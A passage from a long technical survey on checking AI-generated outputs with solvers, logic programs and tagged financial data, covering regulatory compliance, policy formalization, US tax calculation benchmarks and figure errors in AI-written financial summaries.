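The solver can also look for the smallest change that would make the insurer compliant. It keeps the law fixed and searches for the fewest changes to the facts that would avoid the penalty. It found that one change, executing the plan, was enough.

This answer depends on how the encoding treats missing facts. The extracted facts did not include the two other level 3 measures, so the solver could assume that the insurer had taken both, and it did not count these assumptions as changes. If the insurer had taken neither, it would need three changes. The count also ignores the size of each change. Raising the insurer's capital from 111.09 to 200 would also avoid the penalty and counts as one change, although a board would not see finding 80% more capital as equivalent to carrying out a plan. Hsia and colleagues allow changes to have different weights but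 used equal weights by default.

The encoding may also have omitted some of the facts. When a language model without a solver analysed what appears to be the same penalty notice, it listed "Failure to submit a feasible capital improvement plan" as a violation. If that is accurate, the encoding captured whether a plan was submitted but not whether it was feasible, and the solver recommended executing a plan that the regulator had found inadequate.

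### What 87 violations can test

According to a manual review, the model wrote correct solver code without revision for 75 of the 87 cases (86.2%). Errors in the rest included contradictory constraints and fines that remained in place after the firm had become compliant. The success rate is respectable, but each encoding only had to fit the case the model wrote it for.

The encoding also has to produce the expected verdict. If the solver finds that the facts are compatible with no penalty, the system treats the encoding as faulty and regenerates it until the violation appears. This is a sensible way to find bugs when the regulator has already penalised the firm, but an encoding under which every firm breaks the law would also pass.

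Less extreme errors can also go undetected. Suppose the model had set the upper limit of level 3 at 180% instead of 150%. The insurer with 111.09% would still be on level 3, and the solver would return the same verdict, clash and advice. But an insurer with 160% would face two duties that the law does not impose. To find this error, someone has to test ratios on both sides of each threshold, such as 149.9% and 150%, and compare each result with the right answer.

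The study includes no lawful firms, so it doesn't measure how often the system would wrongly accuse one. A firm also can't use the same safeguard to check the sentence "We comply with our capital requirements" before publishing it, because nobody knows in advance the right verdict needed to guide the regeneration.

The study's other headline results are weaker than they look. The solver scored 100% at deciding whether a case could be made compliant, against 33.3% for a language model alone, but the study graded both against the solver's own answers. In the 24 cases with no solution, the researchers had deliberately added contradictions, such as setting a firm's capital to zero while requiring a ratio above 200%. The solver was over 100 times faster than the language model at listing violations (0.021 seconds against 7), but that excludes the average of 37 seconds it took to write the code.

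Hsia and colleagues built a platform in which one language model finds a stored case and its code, and another turns the solver's result into a report for auditors. The paper describes no check of this report against the solver's result, so a firm using such a platform would still need to check the final report.

### Ordering translations by strictness

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks measure how closely three translations of each answer agree. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), a paper from AWS, instead compares several translations of a rule by strictness. One formula is stricter than another if it entails the other but is not entailed by it.

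A formula can be safe without matching the rule exactly. If a company blocks all content that fails the formula, the formula only has to be sufficient, meaning that any content that meets it also meets the rule. A formula that is too strict will block some permitted content, which is a nuisance, but one that is too loose will let violations through.

Their example is a security rule: "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might translate "authenticated" in four ways. It could require that client and server identify each other with certificates, that they do so and the request also carries a signed token for payments, that they do so and the request also comes from an approved network address, or merely that the request has some valid credential. A solver puts these candidates in order, with arrows from stricter to looser:

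```
certificate + token    --\
                          >-->  certificate  -->  any credential
certificate + address  --/
```

The candidate formulas form an entailment graph, in which each arrow runs from a stricter formula to a looser one. The search starts with the strictest candidates and tries to move along the arrows. At each arrow, a language model checks whether the extra cases that the looser formula allows still comply with the rule. It needs to check only those cases because the search has already accepted everything the stricter formula allows. In symbols, if u is a sufficient formula and v is a looser one, then v is sufficient exactly when "v and not u" entails the rule.

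Suppose the service handles card payments on an open network and must follow the card industry's security standard, which in the example requires proof of permission to make payments. Some legitimate requests come from outside any list of approved addresses, so the company cannot require "certificate + address". Moving from "certificate + token" to "certificate" would allow requests without a token. The model rules out that step, so the company should enforce "certificate + token".

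A second search runs the other way, from loose to strict, to find what the rule guarantees. People who rely on the service need this answer because they should assume only what the rule guarantees. For card payments, both searches end at "certificate + token", so the rule has only one meaning there.

In another setting, the service must have two independent layers of protection. Both strict candidates are now sufficient, but the rule does not specify the second layer. The model infers that the rule guarantees only the certificate. The configurations between these two results use certificates throughout but use neither tokens nor approved addresses consistently. Acar and Goldweber call the formula for this gap the ambiguity residue. The company can use it to ask whoever wrote the rule whether the second layer must be a token or an approved address, or whether any independent layer will do.

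The example also shows how much depends on the model's answers. A password plus an approved address would be two layers without a certificate, so the rule probably does not guarantee a certificate.

For Automated Reasoning checks, the safe direction is reversed. They use the policy as a premise to prove a chatbot's answers, and a stricter premise lets them prove more. If a model translated "preferred customers pay no fee" as "nobody pays a fee", the solver would approve an answer that promised any customer no fee. The translated policy must therefore imply no more than the original does. A firm needs to know how a formula will be used before it can tell which mistakes are harmless.

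### Results on cloud security rules

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 rules for configuring Amazon's cloud services. For 44 of them, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert deployed compliant and non-compliant configurations to confirm what each rule allows, then judged the formula each method chose.

| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | Rejected every candidate |
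|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Same model, one question per candidate | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

In the self-consistency method, a model is given all the candidate formulas and picks the one most consistent with the rest. Majority vote picks the formula that occurs most often, counting equivalent versions as one. The vote chose wrongly on one rule, which requires logging for all "methods", the operations a web service offers. Four of the ten candidates accepted a service with no methods configured, and three required at least one. It picked the version that the four candidates shared, but AWS treats a service without logging as a violation.

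The most informative comparison is with the method in the last row of the table, which uses the same model as the entailment graph but has it judge whether each whole formula is sufficient. That method made unsafe choices in a quarter of the cases, while the entailment graph made none in 20. Smaller questions seem easier to answer correctly, but the entailment graph's result is still compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 14%.

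A larger test produced some failures. It covered 152 statements with competing translations, many of them altered versions of the original rules, and gave the model, Claude Opus 4.6, no background information. The model flagged 13 of the entailment graph's choices as suspect, and the researchers inspected those by hand. In three cases, the model had wrongly accepted a step to a looser formula. Three is a minimum, because nobody inspected the other 139 choices and the same model had written the translations, judged the steps and flagged the suspect choices.

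In the remaining ten cases, none of the candidates was sufficient. Acar and Goldweber count these as abstentions and report that the method was safe for at least 98% of the statements. But the software returned a formula each time, because it treats the strictest candidates as sufficient, and only the manual review exposed the problem. If these cases count as failures, at least 13 of the 152 choices (8.6%) were unsafe.

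Cloud security also suits this method. AWS publishes a machine-readable description of each type of resource, which gives the formulas a fixed vocabulary, and an expert can deploy a configuration to see whether it works. Experts cannot run a similar test to find out what "reasonable care" means in an insurance contract.

### Mistakes that every translation shares

Comparing candidates reveals an ambiguity only if they differ. *FCP* (2026), which describes a system for checking AI-written programs, includes a case in which they did not. The task was to write code for a gift card with a $500 cap and a $5 bonus on loads of $100 or more. The program had to reject a load "that would take it over" the cap. Under the literal reading, the program should accept a load of $495.01, because the load itself does not exceed the cap, even though the bonus then pushes the balance to $500.01. Two independent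 translators and all three models that wrote the code counted the bonus towards the cap and rejected the load. The system certified this behaviour three times, which was wrong under the literal reading.

The developers then added another translator, with instructions to adopt a reading that no other translator had chosen. They sent any requirement whose translation differed to a person. This removed the three false certificates but also held back 12 of 87 correct ones. The developers designed the remedy after seeing the failure, so its success on that case is unsurprising.

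Translating a formula back into English can also hide a mistake. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that does this for statements about Java programs and has a model compare the result with the original. In the paper's example, one candidate received a perfect score although it failed when the program handled an empty value. The English description was correct but too general to show the flaw, which automated tests found.

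Monty can then show the programmer a specific case on which two candidates disagree. The researchers simulated the programmer's answers in their experiments. On one dataset, with a small model, the whole method raised the share of returned translations that were correct from 75% to 91.6%. The same idea should work for business rules, because a loan officer who cannot read solver code can still answer "Does an applicant who earns exactly $4,000 pay the fee?"

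Testing with specific numbers can also expose a mistake in the rule itself. In a case from *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a model faithfully translated a mathematical statement that was already false in the source, and only a numerical test flagged the error.

### Solvers against model judges

Researchers disagree about how much a solver adds if a language model must translate its input. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, hold that a system is certified only if every output passes a symbolic check before it reaches the user. They limit this to tasks where someone can specify hard rules, outputs are easy to verify and violations have serious consequences, and they name compliance checking as one such task.

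Kong and colleagues argue that no accuracy rate can certify a particular output. Their main evidence comes from Sudoku. SATNet, a neural network, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer digits filled in. A newer network still failed on about one in ten puzzles with 4,096 samples per puzzle. An ordinary program can check a finished grid in less than a microsecond.

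One system held up as a model solves Sudoku, whose rules need no translation. A neural network reads the digits from images, and a solver completes the grid. Its answer always satisfies the rules, but if the network misreads a digit, the solver completes a different puzzle. A solver given a mistranslated policy likewise solves the wrong problem.

The opposing view is that a model is as likely to err when translating a rule as when judging an answer directly, so using a solver only moves the error to an earlier step. The translation may also discard information that a model judging directly could use. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compares both approaches on the task of deciding whether a contract supports a given statement. Many legally sound inferences did not follow formally without unstated assumptions, and the solver often returned "neutral". Several of the five models tested were most accurate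 when they reasoned over the formulas themselves instead of leaving the verdict to the solver.

Kong and colleagues reply that a model's translation is only a proposal, and that the final step remains sound. If some rules are too vague to formalize, a firm can still certify the rest, which is better than certifying nothing. The reasoning is sound, but that doesn't make the translation any more reliable, and Kong and colleagues list wrong translations among the known failures of models that use solvers. Acar and Goldweber, whose method depends on a solver, concede, "No proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence".

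A better argument for symbolic checking is that a firm translates its policy once, whereas a model judge interprets it afresh for every answer. Employees can read the translation, test it near the thresholds and correct it, which improves every later check. If experts have already written the rules as code, as they have for some tax statutes, no language model needs to translate them. But each new answer still needs translating, and work on the policy can't prevent errors in that step.

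Model judges also miss subtle mistakes. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reviewed 50 cases that Claude Opus 4.5 had judged and found six errors the model had missed. In *AuXSpec*, a judge named a defect and then accepted it on a second reading. Yet formal methods researchers rely on such judges too, because they have few other ways to compare formulas with ordinary language at scale. The proof assistant Lean can confirm only that a mathematical statement is well typed, so *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) also requires two models to agree that the statement has the intended meaning.

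Amazon's main test allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. With one translation per answer, its solver-based check approved 28.0% of correct answers and 4.8% of wrong ones. Three model judges that had to agree approved 32.4% of correct answers and 5.4% of wrong ones. These results are too close to favour either approach, but nobody had vetted the policy models. After people spent several hours revising the Ryanair policy model, the solver-based check approved 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25%, without approving any wrong ones. That test was small, but it suggests that the solver's main advantage is that people can correct the policy model it relies on.

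## Tax calculations by a language model and a logic program

People have already written many tax rules as code, so a language model may need to translate only the facts of a case. Tax errors also have a price, because a wrong return leads to overpaid tax or a penalty. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) uses both features to compare ways of calculating income tax. Its cases come from SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), a dataset based on nine sections of the US federal tax code that SARA's creators edited to remove ambiguity. In 100 of SARA's invented cases, the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct amount to the nearest dollar.

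The researchers compared three methods:

- Direct answer: the model reads the statutes and the facts and calculates the tax itself.
- Model-written program: the model reads the same text and writes a program with the relevant rules and facts, which a computer then runs.
- Hand-translated statutes: people have already turned the statutes into code, and the model translates only the facts. It also sees five similar cases with their correct translations.

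The programs are in Prolog, a language from the 1970s in which a programmer states facts and rules and then asks a question. For the invented lender, a program might look like this:

```
income(ana, 4500).
preferred(X) :- income(X, I), I >= 4000.
fee(X, 0) :- preferred(X).
?- fee(ana, F).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and the last line is a query for Ana's fee. Prolog works backwards from the query. To get a fee of 0, Ana must be a preferred customer, which requires an income of at least $4,000. Her income meets this requirement, so Prolog returns `F = 0`.

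Amazon's service tests an answer that a chatbot has already written, whereas this program produces the answer itself. As a first check, the system defers the case to a tax professional if the program crashes, returns something other than an amount or runs for more than ten seconds. In a stricter check, the model attempts each case twice, independently, and the system releases the answer only if both attempts give the same amount. The attempts can use the same method or different ones.

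### The price of an error

To compare systems that make errors with systems that defer, Jurayj and colleagues put a price on each result:

| Result | Cost |
|---|---|
| Correct tax | $0 |
| Tax too high | The whole overpayment |
| Tax too low by more than $5,000 or 10% of the tax owed, whichever is greater | 20% of the shortfall |
| Tax too low by less than that | $0 |
| Deferral | $270 |

The 20% is the statutory penalty for a "substantial understatement" of income tax, and $270 is what the average American spends on filing, according to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

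Suppose a taxpayer owes $40,000 and the system reports $30,000. Ten percent of the tax owed is $4,000, so the $5,000 limit applies. The $10,000 shortfall exceeds that limit, so the error costs 20% of the shortfall, or $2,000. A report of $36,000 would cost nothing. A report of $50,000 would cost $10,000, five times as much as underreporting by the same amount.

The average over all cases is the system's break-even price, the least a firm could charge if it covered its customers' losses. Deferring every case costs $270, so a system with a higher break-even price is worse than no system.

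The formula assumes that the IRS catches every substantial understatement and that nobody recovers an overpayment, although taxpayers can amend their returns. It omits interest on unpaid tax, the fees for running the model (under $1 per question) and the work of translating the statutes. It also assumes that relying on AI is not negligent. If the IRS disagreed, it could charge the 20% penalty on small shortfalls too.

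The price of a deferral is probably too low. The IRS figure is $270 and 13 hours, but the formula counts only the $270. SARA's taxpayers also owe far more than the average taxpayer, so a professional might well charge them more. Reporting zero tax for everyone would cost $16,227.11 per case, which implies an average tax bill of at least $81,000.

### Few errors or low costs

These are the main results for three OpenAI models, all from 2025:

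| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Deferred | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, model-written program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, model-written program | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5, hand-translated statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, hand-translated statutes, two attempts agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
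| GPT-4.1, hand-translated statutes | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, hand-translated statutes, two attempts agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| GPT-4.1, hand-translated statutes, agrees with direct answer | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |

The o3 model gave more right answers when it wrote a program than when it answered directly, and the average cost of a wrong answer fell from about $14,600 to about $136. GPT-5 gave fewer right answers with a program than with the direct method, but the program method still cost less because it deferred a third of the cases and made smaller errors.

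A few large errors can account for most of the average cost. GPT-4.1 with hand-translated statutes got 87 cases right, the most of any system in the study, but its eight errors cost more than $23,000 in total. Its average cost per case was $247.99, with a 90% margin of $342 either way, so the estimate is very rough. The highest average was $252,027.73 per case, for programs written by the open model Llama 3.3.

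GPT-5 with hand-translated statutes was the cheapest system, at $15.78 per case. Its five deferrals account for $13.50 of that, so its nine errors cost only $2.28 per case, or $228 in total. The paper's text gives $15.78 as the cost of the version that requires two attempts to agree, but its table lists $29.28 for that version. Requiring agreement turned three wrong answers and two right ones into deferrals, which cost $270 each. The remaining errors still cost $2.28 per case, so the three avoided errors apparently had no cost under the formula.

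For GPT-4.1, the same check also stopped three errors, but these included the expensive ones, and the cost fell from $247.99 to $40.08.

Comparing GPT-4.1's program with its direct answer caught all eight errors. The comparison's recall was only about 54%, against 93% for two attempts with the program, and the 53 deferrals account for all of the $143.10. Because there were only eight wrong answers to catch, the actual rate of false approvals could still be as high as 31%.

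The system with no errors therefore cost nine times as much as the one with nine errors. But this ranking depends on the formula. If each wrong return cost the firm another $1,400 or so, such as from complaints and lost clients, the two systems would cost about the same. A tax adviser with a professional duty to clients might reasonably put the cost of an error higher.

### When both attempts make the same mistake

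Agreement between two attempts is a useful release test only if the attempts tend to go wrong in different ways. When o3 answered each case directly twice, they agreed on a wrong amount in 17 cases, and the system still cost $3,472.29 per case. Requiring o3's direct answer to match its program's result reduced the errors to 10 and the cost to $115.90 per case. A firm that makes two attempts at each case should therefore consider using a different method for each.

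Some mistakes come from the facts the model receives. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) added contradictions to SARA cases. In one case, Alice and her husband Bob file separately, and the altered version also states that they file jointly. GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621, the correct tax for the original case, and did not flag the contradiction. The four models that did well on the unaltered cases gave the original answer to 63–76% of the contradictory ones.

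Running these models three times and looking for disagreement flagged only 11–35% of the contradictions. Asking the same model in a separate request whether the facts were consistent flagged 75–83%, but also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the unaltered cases. The comparison may understate how well repeated runs can work, because most of the models ran at a setting that reduces random variation between runs. Still, the separate check takes only one extra request, and firms could run it before any calculation.

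An SMT solver can detect that two premises contradict each other, but a Prolog program won't unless someone writes a rule that forbids the combination. Without that rule, the program can hold "files jointly" and "files separately" as two facts and use whichever one its rules reach first.

The consistency check caught at least 95% of conflicts about filing status but only 30–59% of those about the number of dependents. Some of the conflicts about dependents were not strict contradictions, since a taxpayer can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependent.

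### General rules and exceptions in Catala

GPT-5 got 53 cases right when it had to write the rules as well as the facts, and 86 when people had already translated the statutes, though the five solved examples probably helped too. In *DeonticBench*, a later test by some of the same researchers (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), models had to translate both statutes and facts for each case without this help, and the best result on 35 hard SARA calculations was 44.4%. The statutes are about 6,100 tokens (words or parts of words) long, while the facts of a typical hard case take up about 90, so translating the statutes once avoids repeating most of the work.

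Statutes are hard to translate into code partly because they state a general rule and then add exceptions, sometimes many pages later. Catala is a programming language designed for this structure. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (2022), by Merigoux, one of Catala's creators, uses section 121 of the US tax code as an example. This section lets people who sell their main home exclude the gain from their income if they owned and lived in it for two of the past five years. The limit is $250,000, except that some couples who file jointly can exclude up to $500,000.

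In Catala, a programmer writes the $250,000 limit as the general rule and attaches the $500,000 limit to it as an exception. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain how the language then decides:

| What applies | Result for the section 121 limit |
|---|---|
| The general rule and no exception | $250,000 |
| One exception | $500,000 for a qualifying couple |
| Two or more exceptions | A conflict error |
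| Neither the general rule nor an exception | An "empty" error, which signals a gap in the law |

If Congress added a $400,000 limit for sellers over 70 without saying how it relates to the limit for couples, a qualifying couple aged 75 would trigger both exceptions. Catala would then report a conflict instead of silently choosing one. The Ryanair policy model described earlier lacked this structure, so its general rule and its exception contradicted each other.

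According to Heydari and Leowald, translation into Catala also revealed a bug in the program that France's family benefits agency uses to calculate payments.

Translating tax law into code by hand is still slow, as *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo et al., 2025) notes. The paper tested whether language models could do it for French tax law. Given a few examples, GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala code 88.8% of the time, but valid code can still contain the wrong rule.

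### Translating tax forms automatically

The IRS spent $16 million and more than two years building Direct File, its own filing software. In *Law and Order* (October 2026), Han, Takashima and colleagues try to automate this kind of work. They translate the IRS's forms and instructions rather than the statutes, because the forms already turn the law into steps that an ordinary taxpayer can follow.

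The system creates one function for each cell of a form. For example, the 2025 deduction for state and local taxes is capped at $40,000. The cap falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000, so someone with an income of $550,000 can deduct up to $25,000. A language model writes such functions in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The complete program has more than 10,000 lines.

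The system then runs the program on example returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and compares every cell with its expected value. If a cell is wrong, the model rewrites that cell's function, and the system repeats the process until all cells match. Han and colleagues then froze the program and tested it on returns it had not seen. They compared this method with ordinary debugging, in which the model revises the program without being directed to individual cells.

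| Model (tax year 2025) | Direct answer | Direct answer with web search | Program, first version | After ordinary debugging | After cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | not tested | not tested | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

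The percentages are shares of returns in which every evaluated cell was right. All four models wrote their best programs with the help of test results, but cell-by-cell repair was not consistently better than ordinary debugging. Cell-by-cell repair helped GPT-5.5 a lot with the 2025 forms, but with the 2024 forms it left only 35.3% of returns right, mainly because the refund function was wrong.

The test returns come from *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), which found that the best model of mid-2025 calculated fewer than a third of them correctly. In one example, a model answering directly gave $2,789 as the tax for a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, which matches the usual percentages. But for incomes below $100,000, the IRS requires taxpayers to use a table, which gives $2,792 for heads of household with incomes between $26,000 and $26,050. Jurayj and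 colleagues' formula would assign no cost to this error, though the return is still wrong. Once the table is coded correctly in a program, the program can use it for every return.

A score of 100% does not rule out errors. Han and colleagues report 51 test returns, but their 2025 percentages fit 40 returns for the programs and 50 for the direct answers. Forty correct returns are compatible with an error rate of up to 7%. The test returns also covered only 73% of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take depending on the taxpayer's situation. The example returns used for repair covered 44%.

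Formal comparison found errors that such tests can miss. The researchers took 50 cells from a program by Claude Opus 5.5 and tried to prove that each function always gives the same result as the reference code. They succeeded for 43 and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. Six of these differences came from errors in the model's program. The seventh came from an error in the reference code, which used $400,000 for qualifying widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions. A proof that two programs match would not reveal an error they share, so someone still has to compare them with the instructions.

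### Newer models and fuller returns

SARA has been public since 2020, and newer models may have been trained on its cases. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested for this by asking models to pick the original wording of a SARA case from among paraphrases. After adjusting for guesses, they estimated that Gemini 3 Pro recognised over 90% of the cases and GPT-5.2 about two thirds.

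They also repeated the tax calculations with newer models. GPT-5.1 did best with direct answers, at 82%, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 reached 87.5% with Prolog and hand-translated statutes. The gap was much larger for GPT-4o, from 2024, which got 10% right directly and 82% with Prolog. On SARA's yes-or-no questions, which need less arithmetic, direct answers were better than Prolog.

When Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the numbers in both the statutes and the cases, the average over twelve models fell from 58% to 50% for direct answers and from 83% to 80% with Prolog. They conclude that the logic program makes results more robust. That is true on average, but Gemini 3 Pro lost about as much with Prolog (7 points) as without it (8 points), perhaps because the model still has to translate the changed facts.

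Calculation is also only the last stage of preparing a return, after collecting the documents and entering the information correctly. Bock and colleagues distinguish these stages and assume in their test that the first two were completed without error. The program in *Law and Order* starts from the same point, so it can't detect that a client forgot to mention a second job.

DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University, covers more of the process. It gives an AI agent part of a taxpayer's information, an empty return and IRS guidance. The agent has to realise what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the question asked. An accountant reviewed the 55 cases and the 3,142 rules that produce the correct returns. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right most often, in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final result right most often, in 81.8% of cases. The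 agents filled in the returns themselves, so the results do not show how well they would do if a tested tax program did the calculations.

*A word to the wise* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the Times tested four chatbots on eight fictional tax situations in March 2026. The chatbots got the refund or the tax due wrong by more than $2,000 on average, and still made some mistakes when they had all the necessary forms. The most advanced models did much better when the testers sorted the information by the IRS document it belonged to.

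Corporate tax advice can still be incomplete after a firm has checked every figure with a tested program. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests agents that research questions about US corporate tax and write answers with citations. Numerical questions were the easiest category for nearly every model, with a top score of 88%. But the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, met every requirement in only 49% of its answers. Its other answers often fell short because they left out something a tax professional would have included.

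All of these tests used invented cases rather than real taxpayers' returns. Invented cases have known answers and raise no privacy problems, but their facts are usually clearer than a client's records. Before releasing anything, a firm could get more relevant evidence by running a system on past returns that its staff have prepared and checked, and counting the errors and deferrals.

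## Figures in AI-written financial summaries

A summary of a listed company's results mostly repeats or compares figures that the company has already published, whereas a tax program calculates an amount that nobody knows yet. US listed companies must publish these figures in XBRL, a format that programs can read. Each figure in the financial statements carries a tag that identifies the company, the accounting concept, the period and the unit. For example, a tag might mark 10 million as Acme Inc.'s profit for 2013 in dollars, as in XBRL International's *XBRL Essentials*.

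The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires operating companies to tag their financial statements, and the last deadline for switching to the current tagging format passed in 2021, according to its *Staff Interpretations and FAQs Related to Interactive Data Disclosure*. A firm that uses a language model to summarise results can therefore check the draft against the tagged data instead of asking a second model to read the filing.

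### From a sentence to a tag

Take a sentence about an invented retailer: "Revenue rose 12.4% to $2,061 million in 2025." The check first turns each figure into a record:

```
company   the retailer
measure   revenue
period    1 January to 31 December 2025
unit      US dollars
scale     millions
scope     whole company
value     2,061
```

It then looks for a tagged figure that agrees on every line. The filing has one for 2025, worth $2,061 million, and one for 2024, worth $1,834 million. The growth rate has no tag of its own, so the check recomputes it:

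(2,061 − 1,834) / 1,834 = 227 / 1,834 = 12.377%

This rounds to 12.4%, so the sentence passes. Hall and colleagues' solver-based check for company filings allows a difference of up to half a unit in the last digit, which is 0.05 percentage points here.

That tolerance covers rounding in the answer but not in the inputs. XBRL also records how far the company rounded each figure (SEC's *XBRL Glossary of Terms*). If the retailer rounded to the nearest million, its true growth is between 12.32% and 12.44%, and a company that correctly calculated 12.3% from its unrounded accounts would fail the check. For a small company whose revenue rises from $18 million to $21 million, the same rounding allows anything from 11% to 23%. A careful checker calculates this range before deciding whether a stated growth rate is wrong.

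Small changes to the sentence make it false while leaving 12.4 and 2,061 in place:

| Sentence | Error | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "Revenue rose 12.4% to $2,061 million in the fourth quarter." | Wrong period | No match, because the tagged figure covers twelve months |
| "Revenue rose 12.4% to $2,061 billion in 2025." | Wrong scale | The amount fails, but the growth rate still passes |
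| "Organic revenue rose 12.4% to $2,061 million in 2025." | Different measure | No standard tag, so the check should abstain |

The growth rate in the second sentence passes because multiplying both years' figures by 1,000 doesn't change the percentage. A check that only recomputes ratios would miss the error.

The third sentence is the hardest to handle. Organic revenue usually leaves out the effect of acquisitions. If the retailer bought a chain of shops that added $120 million, organic growth was 5.8%. A careless check would match "organic revenue" to the ordinary revenue tag and approve both figures. Companies define such measures themselves, and dropping one word from a measure's name can change its meaning. Digital Journal's *OpenAI revenue gap report rattles AI stocks* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its "annualized revenue" at close to $50 billion at the end of September 2026. Such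 a figure usually extrapolates a recent month or quarter to a full year, so a summary that called it "revenue" would be wrong even though the number was right.

### Where the formula comes from

Recomputing a figure requires a formula, and a model that used the wrong formula in its answer may use it again in the check. Hall and colleagues let a language model propose a formula but accept it only if it comes from the question, the filing's list of which items make up each total, a documented definition, or the text of the filing. The inputs must come from tagged figures. For example, to check Apple's operating expenses for 2025, the program adds $34,550 million for research and development to $27,601 million for selling and administration, and a solver compares the total of $62,151 million with the model's answer. If the program cannot establish an input or a formula, it abstains.

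Their check approved no wrong answers in any of its tests. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model they tried, it approved 560 of 597 correct answers to questions about company filings, a recall of 94%. This recall is far higher than that of Amazon's check, but the filing questions suit this method unusually well because they come from the same lists of totals that the check uses for its formulas. The filing questions also produced only three wrong answers to catch. On 403 questions from the TAT-DQA dataset, the check abstained on 80 of GPT-5.5's answers and rejected 28 correct ones. A model judge approved 31 wrong answers on that dataset.

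Some of the false rejections came from mistakes in the check itself. In one case, it compared a correct answer for the 2025 financial year with figures for 2026. In another, it confused the values of property before and after depreciation.

Sentences that match can go to an editor, mismatches can go back to the model with the conflicting figures, and a person can review whatever the check could not match. Such feedback seems to help the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 23% of its rejected answers after a general request to try again, and 41% on the first attempt when it also received the solver's diagnosis, although the two groups of answers were not the same.

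### Correct digits in the wrong place

Many simpler checks only test whether a number appears in the source. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested a version of this check on ten small open models that run on a single consumer graphics card. The models answered 1,000 questions about 90 filings from 45 large US companies and had to quote the passage containing each figure. A program checked that the quotation was genuine and contained the answer.

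Across the ten models, 944 of 10,000 answers gave a wrong value and still passed:

| Error in answers that passed | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong scale or unit | 57% |
| Another period or column of the right line | 30% |
| Wrong item | 13% |

One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025. The model quoted the right line, which contains four numbers, but answered −2,874 instead of 3,145. The program could not distinguish the columns. XBRL tags would have exposed most of these errors because they record the period and the full value. Nandula used them as the answer key.

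Letting the models retry after a failed check raised the share of right answers by up to 3.9 percentage points, but for most models it also increased the number of wrong answers that passed. For Microsoft's Phi-4, 16 of 177 retried answers were wrong but passed. Retries could not fix wrong answers that had already passed, because the models retried only rejected answers.

Larger models make the same kinds of mistake, though less often. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, gave 540 questions to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and scored the digits separately from what the digits referred to. Their examples include all three errors from the retailer's sentence:

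| Error | What the model reported | What the filing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026 was $7,832 million (DeepSeek) | That figure comes from a first-quarter report; the year-end figure was $9,227 million |
| Scale | A JPMorgan pay table shows "$0.54 million" (Claude) | $542 |
| Measure | ExxonMobil's current debt was $4,892 million (Claude) | That is only the long-term debt due within a year; current debt was $4,955 million |

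In answers about financial statements, figures with the right digits but the wrong meaning made up 1.8% of Claude's scored claims, 0.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and 5.4% of DeepSeek's. The rates were 17–34% in answers about Form 13F, on which investment managers list their shareholdings. When asked how many Take-Two shares the Point72 group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was the number held by one member of the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

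The errors were most common on a form that does not use XBRL tags, so an XBRL check would miss them there and a firm would need separate rules for that form. The models also had to search for their evidence, so a firm that gives its model the right filing might see fewer errors.

The scoring program itself had faults. After Zhu and colleagues fixed them, the share of Claude's claims that it scored as having the right meaning rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers had not changed. An expert review of the final version still estimated that about 20% of its rejections on meaning and 5% of its approvals were wrong.

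### Models as proofreaders

A firm could skip the matching and ask a model whether the accounts contain an error. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested this with statements from 43 large US companies. It gave fourteen models a checklist of accounting relationships, the 43 clean sets of statements, and 62 sets with one altered figure each. Nine of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrongly flagged 95–100% of the clean statements. They also caught nearly every error, as any program that flagged every set would.

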